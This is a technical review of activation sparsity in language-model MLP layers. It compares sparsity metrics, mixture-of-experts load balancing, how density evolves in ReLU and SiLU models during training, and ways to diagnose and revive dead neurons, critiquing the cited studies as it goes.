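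A cut-off proportional to the layer's scale avoids this, such as 1% of the root mean square of all activations in the layer, recalculated at every checkpoint. In the example this is about 0.015, which makes one neuron inactive. But if the largest activation were 4,000 instead of 4, the cut-off would rise to about 13 and the other nine neurons would become inactive, although their values were unchanged. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, suspect that such outliers explain some unusually high sparsities they found in the gates of Gemma 3 27B. To correct for a change in a single neuron's u and v, which a layer-wide scale doesn't do, one can multiply |h| by the length of v. This product is the size of what the neuron adds to the stream.

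In gated blocks, researchers also differ on which number they compare with the cut-off. *Prox* (2026) describes one method that selects neurons by the gate's value, f(g · x), and another, COUNTDOWN, that selects them by the other branch, u · x. These methods aim to skip computation, so they need an early indication of which neurons matter. A log can use the full product of the two branches because it doesn't need to skip computation.

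Some sparsity measures don't use a cut-off. Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of absolute values, L1, with the square root of the sum of squares, L2. For n values it is (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1), which is 0 when all the values have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. The ten activations score 0.65. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, argued that a sparsity measure should not depend on scale and should change only slightly when the data change slightly. They tested several measures on synthetic data built from a known number of active features. Counting nonzero coefficients overestimated this number, while dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one came close when few features were active. Their test concerned learned features, and neurons in a smooth network have no equivalent true count to check a measure against.

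### Cut-offs based on lost performance

A neuron can also count as inactive if the model can do without it on that token. Luo and colleagues define their metric, CETT-PPL-1%, as follows:

1. For each token, compute every neuron's output vector, n_i = h_i × v_i.
2. In each layer, let D be the set of neurons whose output vectors are shorter than a threshold ε. Removing them causes a relative error of ‖sum of n_i over D‖ / ‖sum of n_i over all neurons‖. This is the CETT, short for cumulative errors of tail truncation.
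3. Choose ε separately for each layer so that every layer has the same CETT.
4. Adjust that shared CETT by binary search until the model's perplexity on validation text is 1% higher with the neurons in D removed than with all neurons present.

The sparsity is then the average share of neurons in D. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1% rise in perplexity means the loss goes up by about 0.01.

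Some evidence supports the 1% tolerance. At that tolerance, removing the neurons in D lowered reading-comprehension scores by an average of 0.3 points across ten models, from a base of 41.9. The loss was 2.2 points at a 5% tolerance and 3.6 at 10%. The metric also changes the result for ReLU models. In one with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of active neurons was 61% lower than under the exact-zero rule, because many positive activations had almost no effect.

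Luo and colleagues compared CETT with using a fixed threshold and with keeping the same number of neurons in every layer. CETT raised perplexity the least at any given sparsity. But the alternatives selected neurons by the gate's value alone, while CETT used each neuron's complete output. Some of CETT's advantage may therefore come from measuring a better quantity rather than from adapting the threshold to each layer.

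To measure a series of checkpoints, Luo and colleagues searched for the CETT value that raised average perplexity by 1% over the last five pre-training checkpoints, then used it for the whole run. Using one value makes the curve smoother, but perplexity at earlier checkpoints may rise by more or less than 1%. Repeating the search at every checkpoint would hold the rise in perplexity constant but let the error in each layer's output vary. A log should record whether the CETT value was fixed or searched for at each checkpoint.

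Szatkowski and colleagues proposed a newer metric, critical sparsity: the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of tasks. For each token, they keep the smallest set of values that holds a fraction p of the total absolute value, set the rest to zero, and repeat this for a range of p. The method needs no calibration data and can be applied to any part of the block, which gives quite different results for the same model:

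| Model | Full product | Gate value | Other branch (u · x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The gate tolerates less sparsity than the other branch in the smaller Gemma model, but more in the larger one. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks. A 1% loss of accuracy is a small change to measure, equal to six questions for a model that gets 600 of 1,000 right.

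The two metrics depend on the test data, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. A neuron that matters only for rare text can be dispensable on nearly every validation token. Both metrics require many runs of the model, whereas a cut-off relative to the layer's scale needs only the stored histograms and some sums. A practical compromise is to use the relative cut-off at every checkpoint and a performance-based one at a few, to see whether the two give the same trend.

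### Expert load in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in some or all layers with many smaller MLPs, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the N experts and sends the token to the k highest-scoring ones. An expert's load is the share of tokens it receives, which is activation frequency measured for a whole expert rather than a single neuron. Every token activates exactly k experts, so density is always k/N and only the spread of loads can vary.

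Designers usually try to make that spread small. Otherwise, a few experts can get most of the tokens, and therefore most of the training, which leads the router to send them even more. Uneven loads also slow down training when the experts are on different devices. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to add the term N × Σ f_i P_i to the loss, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens routed to expert i and P_i is the router's average probability for it. With four experts and one chosen per token, the term is 1 if tokens and probability are spread evenly and 4 if one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability.

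*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes an alternative that lowers the router's scores for overloaded experts and raises them for underloaded ones, without an extra loss. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) used a tuned version of this approach and found that the largest deviation in load fell very quickly and stayed low.

Even loads in such a model show that the balancing works, but not that the text needs every expert equally, because the balancing pushes towards even loads either way. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may need uneven specialisation while the hardware works best with even loads. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fitted 16 experts to problems with known mixture weights, and found that a penalty on uneven use could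 make training succeed less often even when the true weights were uniform.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that strongly specialised experts can have perfectly balanced loads. Whether experts specialise can depend on how much text the balancing term covers. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. When they balanced loads within groups of four sequences, the router had to spread even a passage of code over all the experts, and the experts hardly specialised by subject. When they balanced over 512 sequences, experts developed clear preferences for code, mathematics or Chinese text, and perplexity fell from 8.17 to 8.04. Balancing over a small random sample of tokens from those sequences worked almost as well, so the gain came from the variety of the text rather than the amount.

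A log for such a model should therefore record expert load separately for each source of text, along with the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences over which load is balanced. For neurons inside an expert, it must also record whether frequency is measured over all tokens or only those routed to that expert. In a model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token, the average expert receives 6.25% of tokens. If a neuron in an expert with that load fires on 20% of the tokens the expert receives, its frequency over the whole probe set is 1.25%.

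## How activation frequency and sparsity change during training

In a ReLU network with random starting weights, about half of a layer's neurons are active on each token, because a random dot product is as likely to be positive as negative. Training usually reduces this share to between 2% and 20%, and most of the drop happens early. After that, how the share changes depends on the layer and probably on the activation function.

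### The fall in density and the role of the data

Li, You and colleagues published the best-known early curves of activation density in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022). They trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers of 3,072 ReLU neurons, to fill in missing stretches of web text. Mean activation density started at about 50%, dropped early in training and then stayed fairly stable, ending at 2.7% after 100,000 steps. Final density ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

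A mean of 2.7% could come from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do. To check, Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a fully trained T5-Base. In the first layer, 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, but even the least active fired on about 0.001% of them, or roughly four tokens. The other layers looked similar.

They then tested whether the data caused the sparsity. For this they used a vision transformer, which classifies images, and replaced parts of its training data with random values:

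| Training data | Density after training |
|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
| Images made of random pixels | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random images and labels, none ever repeated | Roughly 10–20% in layers 5 to 8 |

With random labels, the network can't learn anything general about the images, and random pixels contain no structure. If examples never repeat, the network can't memorise them either. Density still ended far below 50% in all three experiments, so sparsity doesn't require meaningful data. But the data did affect the final density. With random examples that never repeated, the middle layers stayed considerably denser than with real images, while the first four layers became sparser.

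### Why gradient descent could switch neurons off

Li and colleagues suggested that sparsity comes from the way gradient descent changes an untrained network. Suppose the network's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, f = Σ h_i v_i, and the loss is half the squared distance between f and the target y. If neuron i's activation grows slightly, the loss changes at the rate

```
h_i ‖v_i‖²  +  Σ over other neurons j of h_j (v_i · v_j)  −  v_i · y
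```

At the start of training, the output vectors are random, independent of each other and of the target, and zero on average, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive whenever the neuron is active, so gradient descent lowers the activation on average. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation reduces that noise and therefore the error. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

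The proof applies only at initialisation, because after the first update the output vectors depend on the targets. It also covers only neurons whose outputs go straight into a final linear layer. It doesn't quite explain why neurons switch off, since for squared error the push towards zero shrinks with the activation and disappears when the activation reaches zero.

The missing step may be that a neuron uses the same input weights u for every token. An update that lowers u · x on a token where the neuron fires strongly also lowers it on tokens with similar inputs. If the neuron was only just active on one of those tokens, u · x can fall below zero there.

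Measurements on BERT, another language model, fit this account. Li and colleagues found that the values of u · x, before the activation function, were centred on zero at first, but their mean soon became negative. The same happened when GELU or a sigmoid replaced ReLU. With tanh, the distribution looked different and no sparsity appeared. ReLU, GELU and sigmoid all give small outputs for strongly negative inputs, whereas tanh gives an output close to −1, so a negative shift would not bring a tanh neuron's output closer to zero. However, the tanh model was also much less accurate, so it is a weak comparison.

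### Differences between layers

Wild and Anderson measured the fall in each layer of a six-layer transformer that predicts the next token. Each layer had 32,768 ReLU neurons, over ten times as many as in T5-Base. They trained the model for a million steps on C4, a collection of web pages, though the measurements mostly settled by about step 70,000. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 5,000 steps and then declined along a cosine curve.

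In the table below, "on" means a neuron fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. All figures are percentages of the layer's neurons.

| Layer | Active per token, at end | On in first batch | Turned on | Turned off | On at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 97.0 | 0.05 | 83.8 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 93.2 | 1.7 | 15.6 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 90.9 | 2.6 | 22.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 89.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 73.0 |
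| 5 | 2.6 | 88.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 95.6 |

The first and last layers ended with similar densities, but activity in the last layer was spread over many more neurons. In the first layer, each token activated about 1,340 of the roughly 4,360 neurons that fired anywhere in the batch, compared with about 980 of 31,300 in the last. Among the neurons that fired in a given sequence, the most frequently active tenth fired on at least 94.6% of its tokens in the first layer and at least 6.9% in the last.

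Some neurons were silent before training, especially in the deeper layers. If each neuron had an independent 50% chance of firing on each token, practically none would stay silent for 8,192 tokens, so the inputs to these layers must already have been similar across tokens. Wild and Anderson suggest that even random layers shift the inputs to later layers in a way that induces sparsity.

More silent neurons also became active in the deeper layers, only partly because those layers started with more of them. About 98% of the neurons that started silent became active in the last layer, compared with 72% in the fifth, 39% in the fourth and less than 2% in the first. A ReLU neuron that is silent on every token gets no gradient, so changes in earlier layers most likely activated these neurons by shifting their inputs.

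Which layers are densest varies between models. In Wild and Anderson's model, the middle layers were the densest per token. In the models that Li and colleagues trained, the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones. The two studies differ in architecture, training task and number of neurons per layer, and any of these might explain the different results.

### The order in which layers become sparse

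In Wild and Anderson's model, density fell first in the last layer, then in the fifth, and then in the lower layers in nearly descending order. The median activation frequency, which they calculated over the neurons that fired in a sequence, fell in the same order. But in the first layer it later rose, while the number of neurons in use dropped steeply. Wild and Anderson conclude that the layer came to use fewer neurons more often.

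The rising median is weak evidence for this, because it leaves out silent neurons and so can rise simply because rarely active ones have gone silent. Density doesn't settle the question either, since losing rarely active neurons hardly changes it. A better test would select the neurons still active at the end of training and plot their frequencies from the first checkpoint onwards. Wild and Anderson are right only if those neurons' frequencies rose.

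Few neurons turned off in the first 8,000 steps, which Wild and Anderson describe as the period with the highest learning rate. They argue that if large updates were turning neurons off by accident, most of the losses should have come then. But if the cosine curve covers the rest of the million steps, the learning rate was still at about 99.5% of its peak at step 50,000, by which time the number of neurons in use had roughly settled. Almost the whole collapse would then have happened near the peak rate.

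### Learning rate, width and depth

To test the effect of the learning rate, Wild and Anderson trained the same model with four different peak rates. The share of neurons in use at the end, again per 8,192-token batch, was as follows:

| Peak learning rate | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 55.8% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.002 | 24.8% | 63.5% | 98.0% | 72.2% |
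| 0.003 | 13.3% | 71.0% | 95.6% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 69.9% |

Wild and Anderson conclude that lower learning rates leave more neurons in use. The total in use was higher at 0.001 than at 0.003, but not every layer followed this pattern. The third layer used fewer neurons at each lower rate, and the first used more at 0.005 than at 0.003. The model trained at 0.003 also performed best, so differences in how well the models learned may explain some of the changes. At all four rates, however, the first layer used by far the smallest share of its neurons.

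They also compared models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer. Wider layers used a smaller share of their neurons, both per token and per batch. They suggest this may be because good performance needs a certain number of neurons and additional ones matter less. Li and colleagues found that the share also fell with width in T5, but the number of active neurons per token still rose, so a fixed requirement can't fully explain the fall.

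The effect of depth is less clear. Wild and Anderson trained models with 6, 10 and 14 layers and found no consistent trend in density, although deeper models tended to use more of their neurons per batch. In the 14-layer model, the seventh layer used a very small share of its neurons, much like the first, so heavy disuse is not unique to the first layer.

Luo and colleagues varied the width and depth of ReLU models while keeping their size at 0.1 billion parameters. The density they projected for unlimited training data rose linearly with the ratio of residual stream width to number of layers until the ratio reached about 114, then stayed around 8%. Below that ratio, narrower, deeper models were therefore sparser. This is compatible with the results on wider layers, because Li and colleagues and Wild and Anderson added neurons without changing the number of layers, while Luo and colleagues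 removed layers as they widened the whole model.

### Opposite trends in ReLU and SiLU models

Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in two versions, one with ReLU and one with SiLU. They used the CETT-PPL-1% metric, which treats a neuron as inactive on a token if its output is small enough to drop at little cost to perplexity. As training continued, density fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models. They fitted these curves:

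```
ReLU:  density = A + exp(b − c × D^α)
SiLU:  density = A − c / D^α
```

D is the number of training tokens in billions, and A is the density the curve approaches with unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each model. For the 0.8-billion-parameter models, the constants give these densities:

| Training tokens | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% |
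| 100 billion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit | 7.2% | 38.3% |

The ReLU curve also fitted a larger model with 2.4 billion parameters, which they trained on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its limit was 6.5%.

The formulas describe training only after the learning-rate warm-up, because Luo and colleagues left out the earlier checkpoints. The ReLU formula for the 0.8-billion-parameter model gives a density of 10.3% at zero tokens, although about half of all neurons fire in an untrained ReLU network. The SiLU formula gives a negative density below about 1.5 billion tokens. A SiLU model could therefore become sparser at first and then denser without the fitted curve showing it.

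The measurement could also bias the trend, because the tolerance for output error was chosen using only the last five checkpoints. If it was too strict for the early checkpoints, the measurement would have counted too many neurons as active there, exaggerating the fall in ReLU models and hiding part of the rise in SiLU models. A tolerance that was too lenient would do the reverse. An error in the same direction for both types of model therefore couldn't produce both trends, but errors in opposite directions could. Repeating the search for a tolerance at every checkpoint would settle this.

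Other teams have also found evidence for the ReLU result, but the SiLU result is based on five models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, all from one team and measured with one metric. The SiLU result is plausible but needs replication, particularly because gated blocks with smooth activation functions are now common.

It is also consistent with the negative shift that Li and colleagues saw with GELU. SiLU's negative outputs are small, but the other branch of a gated block can multiply them into a substantial contribution. A neuron can therefore still count as active under this metric when its input becomes more negative.

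Later training stages may change sparsity in gated models too. Szatkowski and colleagues compared Gemma 3 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy. For the full product h, it rose from 58.6% to 62.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 69.5% to 78.8% in the 12-billion-parameter model, but barely changed in the smallest model. Tuning may have concentrated the activity in fewer neurons. It may also have made the test tasks easier for the larger models, so they could lose more activations before their answers changed.

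### Recent measurements with squared ReLU

Some newer models use squared ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and the square of positive ones, so their sparsity can be measured by counting exact zeros. Zhu and colleagues trained one such model, Modded-NanoGPT, with 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and measured every layer on the same 4.2 million validation tokens at each checkpoint. Sparsity began at about 50% and rose rapidly to 82%. For each layer, they plotted both the mean sparsity and the sparsity of the least sparse of 256 batches, which shows whether any batch had much denser activations than average.

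Their sample was fixed, so a change of text did not cause the rise. But they measured only every 300 steps in a run of 3,350, which gives 12 points and no detail of the first 300 steps. In models that Cetin and colleagues trained with a penalty on activity, sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens, so measuring more often early in training would be worthwhile for this kind of model.

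Modded-NanoGPT's final density of about 18% is much higher than the averages for the other language models described here that use ReLU or squared ReLU. Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged about 7%, and its individually listed layers ranged from 2.8% to 13.5%. The two models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. Luo and colleagues found that the limiting density of ReLU models depended only weakly on size, rising from 6.1% at 0.1 billion parameters to 7.8% at 1.2 billion.

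### Gradient dynamics, specialisation or the data

The gradient explanation accounts well for an early fall that happens even with random data. It doesn't explain why almost all the silent neurons in Wild and Anderson's last layer became active, or why density in ReLU models keeps falling slowly for tens of billions of tokens. The proof covers only the first step, so other processes could drive the later changes.

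One possible explanation is that neurons specialise, each coming to respond to a narrower range of inputs. Wild and Anderson describe two extremes. In one, every token activates the same neurons, and the information lies in how strongly each fires. In the other, neurons are either on or off and the information lies in which ones are on, so a layer needs many neurons that each fire rarely. They suggest that the first layer is closer to the first extreme and the last two layers to the second. This fits their measurements, but they didn't test what the neurons responded to.

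Luo and colleagues also favour specialisation. They report that smaller models approach their limiting density faster. They reason that a larger model has many more ways to divide its neurons into groups with different functions, so it takes longer to settle on one. But gradient descent doesn't search through the possible groupings one by one, so their number needn't determine how long training takes. The evidence for faster convergence is also doubtful, because it rests on the smaller models' steeper curves, and a curve can be steeper because its total change is larger. According to the fitted constants, after 100 tokens per parameter the 0.1-billion-parameter SiLU model is still 3.4 percentage points from its limit, while the 0.8-billion-parameter model is 0.7 points away.

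Early evidence that training data affect activation sparsity comes from recurrent networks, an older type of language model. In *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained one with 200 units per layer on Wikipedia. They measured how concentrated each activation vector was by dividing its L2 norm by its L1 norm, which gives higher values when a few units dominate. The lower recurrent layer quickly learned more concentrated activations for common input words than for rare ones. This suggests that how often a network sees a word affects how many units represent it. However, they measured concentration rather than zeros, and common words differ from rare ones in other ways, such as tending to be function words and depending less on distant context.

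*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) examines the proposal that sparsity goes with flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. A link is plausible because if a neuron's activation is zero on a token, changing its output weights can't affect the loss on that token. But this could mean that sparsity makes a minimum flat, rather than that training favors flat minima and produces sparsity as a result. The paper's experiments used one pretraining run per model, so they don't show how much sparsity varies between random seeds.

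Activation frequency alone can't show whether a neuron that fires less often has also become more selective. Suppose a probe set is half code and half prose, and a neuron's frequency falls from 50% to 5%. If it now fires on 5% of the tokens in each half, it has become less active but doesn't favor either kind of text. If it fires on 9.5% of code tokens and 0.5% of prose tokens, its overall frequency is still 5%, but it fires mostly on code.

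Even this preference wouldn't prove that the neuron had learned to detect code, because an untrained neuron with a raised threshold fires only on the inputs furthest along its random direction, and these might be mostly code. A fair comparison would apply the neuron's original input weights to the trained network's inputs and raise the threshold until the neuron fires on 5% of tokens. If trained neurons are consistently more selective than these controls, they have specialised. Otherwise, a general shift towards negative inputs is enough to explain the lower frequency.

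To isolate the role of the data, one could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, one on ordinary text and the other on tokens drawn independently at their usual frequencies. The second copy would see common and rare words but no grammar or meaning, so any part of the fall that appears in both copies doesn't depend on the structure of language. A third copy, trained on tokens that are all equally common, would show how much of that shared fall depends on word frequency.

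## Finding dead neurons and their causes

A neuron that stays silent on a sample may be permanently dead or may simply fire rarely, and these cases have opposite meanings for capacity. A permanently dead neuron is an unused part of the network, while a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens may be reserved for one rare feature. The diagnosis has four steps:

1. List the neurons that are silent in the current batch.
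2. Run a large, varied sample through the same checkpoint and keep only the neurons that are silent on all of it.
3. Repeat this at later checkpoints and keep the neurons that stay silent.
4. Check whether the loss still produces a gradient for the remaining neurons' weights. Without one, the optimiser has no reason to change them.

For the first step, Cetin and colleagues recorded when each neuron was last nonzero. They counted a neuron as dead if it had been inactive for a whole training step of 1,048,576 tokens. A neuron that fires rarely can be inactive for that long, so the count will include some living neurons. The record takes one integer per neuron and shows whether a neuron has been inactive for one step or 5,000.

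The less often a neuron used to fire, the longer it must stay silent before the silence suggests that it is dead. A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens has about a 0.1% chance of staying silent for 66 tokens in a row. For a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens, a silence of about 6,900 tokens is equally unlikely. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) therefore compares each silence with the neuron's own past gaps between firings. It proves that, in a simplified model, using one fixed limit for all neurons can be far less accurate when their firing rates differ widely.

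The second step needs varied text as well as a lot of it. For *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) used over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, court opinions and medical abstracts. They found some neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. These neurons would look dead in a log that left out those positions.

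The useful number for the third step is the share of neurons silent at an earlier checkpoint that are also silent at a later one. This share can be very low. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, nearly all the initially silent neurons revived.

### Why a silent neuron stops learning and how it can revive

Take an ungated neuron with input weights u, output weights v and activation h = f(u · x). Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. On one token, the neuron's weights get these gradients:

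```
gradient for u = (v · d) × f'(u · x) × x
gradient for v = h × d
```

For ReLU, both the activation h and the slope f' are zero when u · x is negative, so both gradients are zero. If u · x is negative on every token in the batch, the loss contributes no gradient to either set of weights. An optimiser with momentum may keep moving them for a few dozen steps, because it averages over past gradients. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, doesn't reactivate a neuron without a bias, because shrinking u can't change the sign of u · x.

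The neuron can still revive if its inputs change. Suppose u is (1, −2) and x is (1, 1), so u · x is −1. If the earlier layers, which are still learning, move x to (3, 1), u · x becomes 1, so the neuron fires and its weights get a gradient again. Revival was rare in Wild and Anderson's first layer, probably because only the token embeddings and one attention block come before the first MLP, so its inputs have fewer ways to change.

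A silent ReLU neuron also passes no gradient back to earlier layers. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found noticeably weaker gradients in a network with many such neurons than in an ordinary network given the same data. The effect should be smaller in a transformer, because the residual stream carries gradients around each MLP.

In a gated block with ReLU on the gate, a closed gate removes the gradient for all three sets of weights. With SiLU, the gradient shrinks but doesn't disappear. The slope is about −0.03 at an input of −5 and −0.0004 at −10. A SiLU neuron can therefore be nearly inactive and learn very slowly, so whoever measures dead neurons has to choose how little activity or learning counts as dead.

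### The dormant-neuron score

A popular way to make that decision comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each neuron this score:

```
s_i = (mean of |h_i| over the inputs) / (average of that mean over the layer's neurons)
```

A neuron is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less. With τ = 0, a neuron is dormant only if it outputs zero for every input in the sample.

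Suppose a layer's five neurons have mean absolute activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01. The layer's average is 0.4, so their scores are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 0.225 and 0.025. At τ = 0.1, only the last is dormant. The paper's text describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but the formula makes them average 1. Normalising them to sum to 1 would give the fourth neuron a score of 0.045, making it dormant too. In a layer of 512 neurons, the average score would then be about 0.002, and a threshold of 0.1 would make nearly every neuron dormant.

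Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant neurons rose steadily as agents learned to play Atari games. To find out why, they trained one image classifier with fixed labels and another whose labels they reshuffled periodically. Dormancy fell with fixed labels and jumped at each reshuffle. It also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but fell when those agents had fixed random targets. This is good evidence that changing targets, rather than changing inputs, caused most of the dormancy in these agents. A language model's targets don't change like this during pretraining, so its dead neurons must have a different cause.

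Sokar and colleagues also concluded that dormant neurons stay dormant. They measured the overlap between the neurons currently dormant and those dormant earlier, but divided it by the size of the smaller set, which can hide revivals. If 100 neurons were dormant earlier and 40 of them are the only ones dormant now, the overlap is 40/40, or 100%, although 60 neurons have revived. Their other test is more convincing. Permanently removing every neuron they found dormant didn't hurt the agent's performance, so the agent didn't need those neurons even if some would have revived.

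Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant neurons new random input weights and sets their output weights, v, to zero so that the revived neurons don't disturb the network's output. A revived neuron's input weights get no gradient while v is zero, but v gets a gradient as soon as the neuron fires. ReDo reduced dormancy and improved performance, particularly when the agent made many weight updates for each new piece of experience.

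The score has since drawn criticism for measuring how strongly a neuron fires instead of whether it can learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, point to three problems in newer networks:

- When several branches join, an activation measured after the join doesn't show what each branch contributed.
- With activation functions other than ReLU, a small output doesn't mean that the neuron has stopped learning.
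- Normalisation rescales a whole layer's values, so a neuron's score can change because of the others.

They keep the form of the score but replace activations with gradients. In a network that controls a simulated dog, ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones. That comparison is partly circular, because they define the ability to learn by the size of the gradient. Resets based on gradients also improved performance in several networks, which is stronger evidence.

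Anyone who copies their score should check which gradient the code records. The formula uses the gradient with respect to the activation h, which for an ungated neuron is v · d. This gradient can be large for a dead ReLU neuron even though the neuron's weights get no gradient. To find dead neurons, the code should log the gradient with respect to the input weights. A small value there doesn't prove that a neuron is dead, since the gradient may also be small for a neuron that already works well.

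### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues made the best-known count of dead neurons in large language models. They examined OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on any of the 20 million tokens tested. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their living neurons fired less often.

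Voita and colleagues explain this by the number of things each layer has to represent. Early layers mostly detect a limited set of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a large model can have separate neurons for some of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent a much greater variety of meanings and need all their neurons. As evidence, Voita and colleagues point to 5,351 neurons in the largest model that each detected between one and five specific tokens, usually variants of the same word. If this explanation is right, dead neurons in early layers indicate spare capacity.

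They acknowledge that some of the "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare for their sample. OPT trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron that fired on one token in 10 million would have fired 18,000 times during training, perhaps enough to learn something. It could still stay silent on the sample's 20 million tokens. But a layer would need an implausible number of such specialised neurons to explain why 70% of its neurons never fired in the sample.

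The 350-million-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation, because it had no dead neurons. It normalises values after each attention and MLP block, whereas the other models in the family do so before. Early layers have the same simple patterns to detect in both designs, so the number of patterns can't be the whole reason why neurons die. Only one model normalises values this way, so we can't be certain that the position of the normalisation is responsible, but the result makes it risky to treat a dead-neuron count as a direct measure of unused capacity.

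### A penalty on activity

OPT's neurons died without any deliberate pressure towards sparsity. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia added such pressure in March 2026. They used ReLU on the gate and added an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient times the average absolute activation. Their main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers of 5,632 neurons each, trained on 30 billion tokens.

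Without a penalty, 911 neurons per layer were active on the average token, or 16%. The paper describes this as more than 20% sparsity, but 84% of neurons were inactive. With the penalty coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, 0.00002, only 29 were active, or 0.5%. This coefficient can't be reused without also averaging the penalty over the neurons in a layer, because summing instead would make the penalty 5,632 times as strong.

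At the recommended coefficient, over 30% of neurons were dead on average across layers, and the share rose at every higher coefficient. Like sparsity, the number of dead neurons settled after about 1,000 steps.

The form of the penalty suggests why this happens so early. It pushes every active neuron down with the same force, regardless of how large its activation is or how much it helps prediction. At the start of training, few neurons are useful enough for the prediction loss to counteract the penalty. Once a neuron is inactive on every token, it gets no gradient from either the prediction loss or the penalty.

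The surviving activity varied across layers and tokens. In a sample of about a million tokens, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. Common parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", activated the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. The first tokens of a text also activated far more neurons than later ones. Cetin and colleagues interpret this as the model using more computation where there is more information to process or less context. At the highest coefficient, the average number of active neurons fell below one, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

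They then tried two ways to prevent neuron death. In one, they trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and raised it gradually over the next 5,000. In the other, they reinitialised dead neurons after every step by mixing noise into the gate weights of each neuron whose gate had stayed shut:

```
new gate weights = 0.9 × old gate weights + 0.1 × random weights
```

The random weights had the same spread as those at the start of training. A neuron that stays dead for seven steps keeps less than half of its old gate weights. Both methods almost entirely prevented dead neurons, with these results:

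| Training | Final L1 coefficient | Active neurons per token | Task accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| Penalty from the start | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Penalty with reinitialisation | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| Penalty raised gradually | 0.0003 | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

The gradual version left nearly four times as many neurons active, although its final coefficient was 15 times as high (the paper's text says ten). Neurons that have already learned something useful seem more likely to stay active under the penalty. But activity kept increasing during training, and higher coefficients made training unstable. This version ran only 1.9% faster than the model without a penalty, compared with 19.1% for reinitialisation, so it lost most of the benefit that Cetin and colleagues wanted from sparsity.

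Reinitialisation is the better way to keep a model sparse without dead neurons, but it did little to improve the model's predictions. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance in a single run, and the loss was 0.001 higher. The penalty had raised the loss by 0.042, equivalent to about 4% higher perplexity, and reviving the dead neurons reversed none of that increase.

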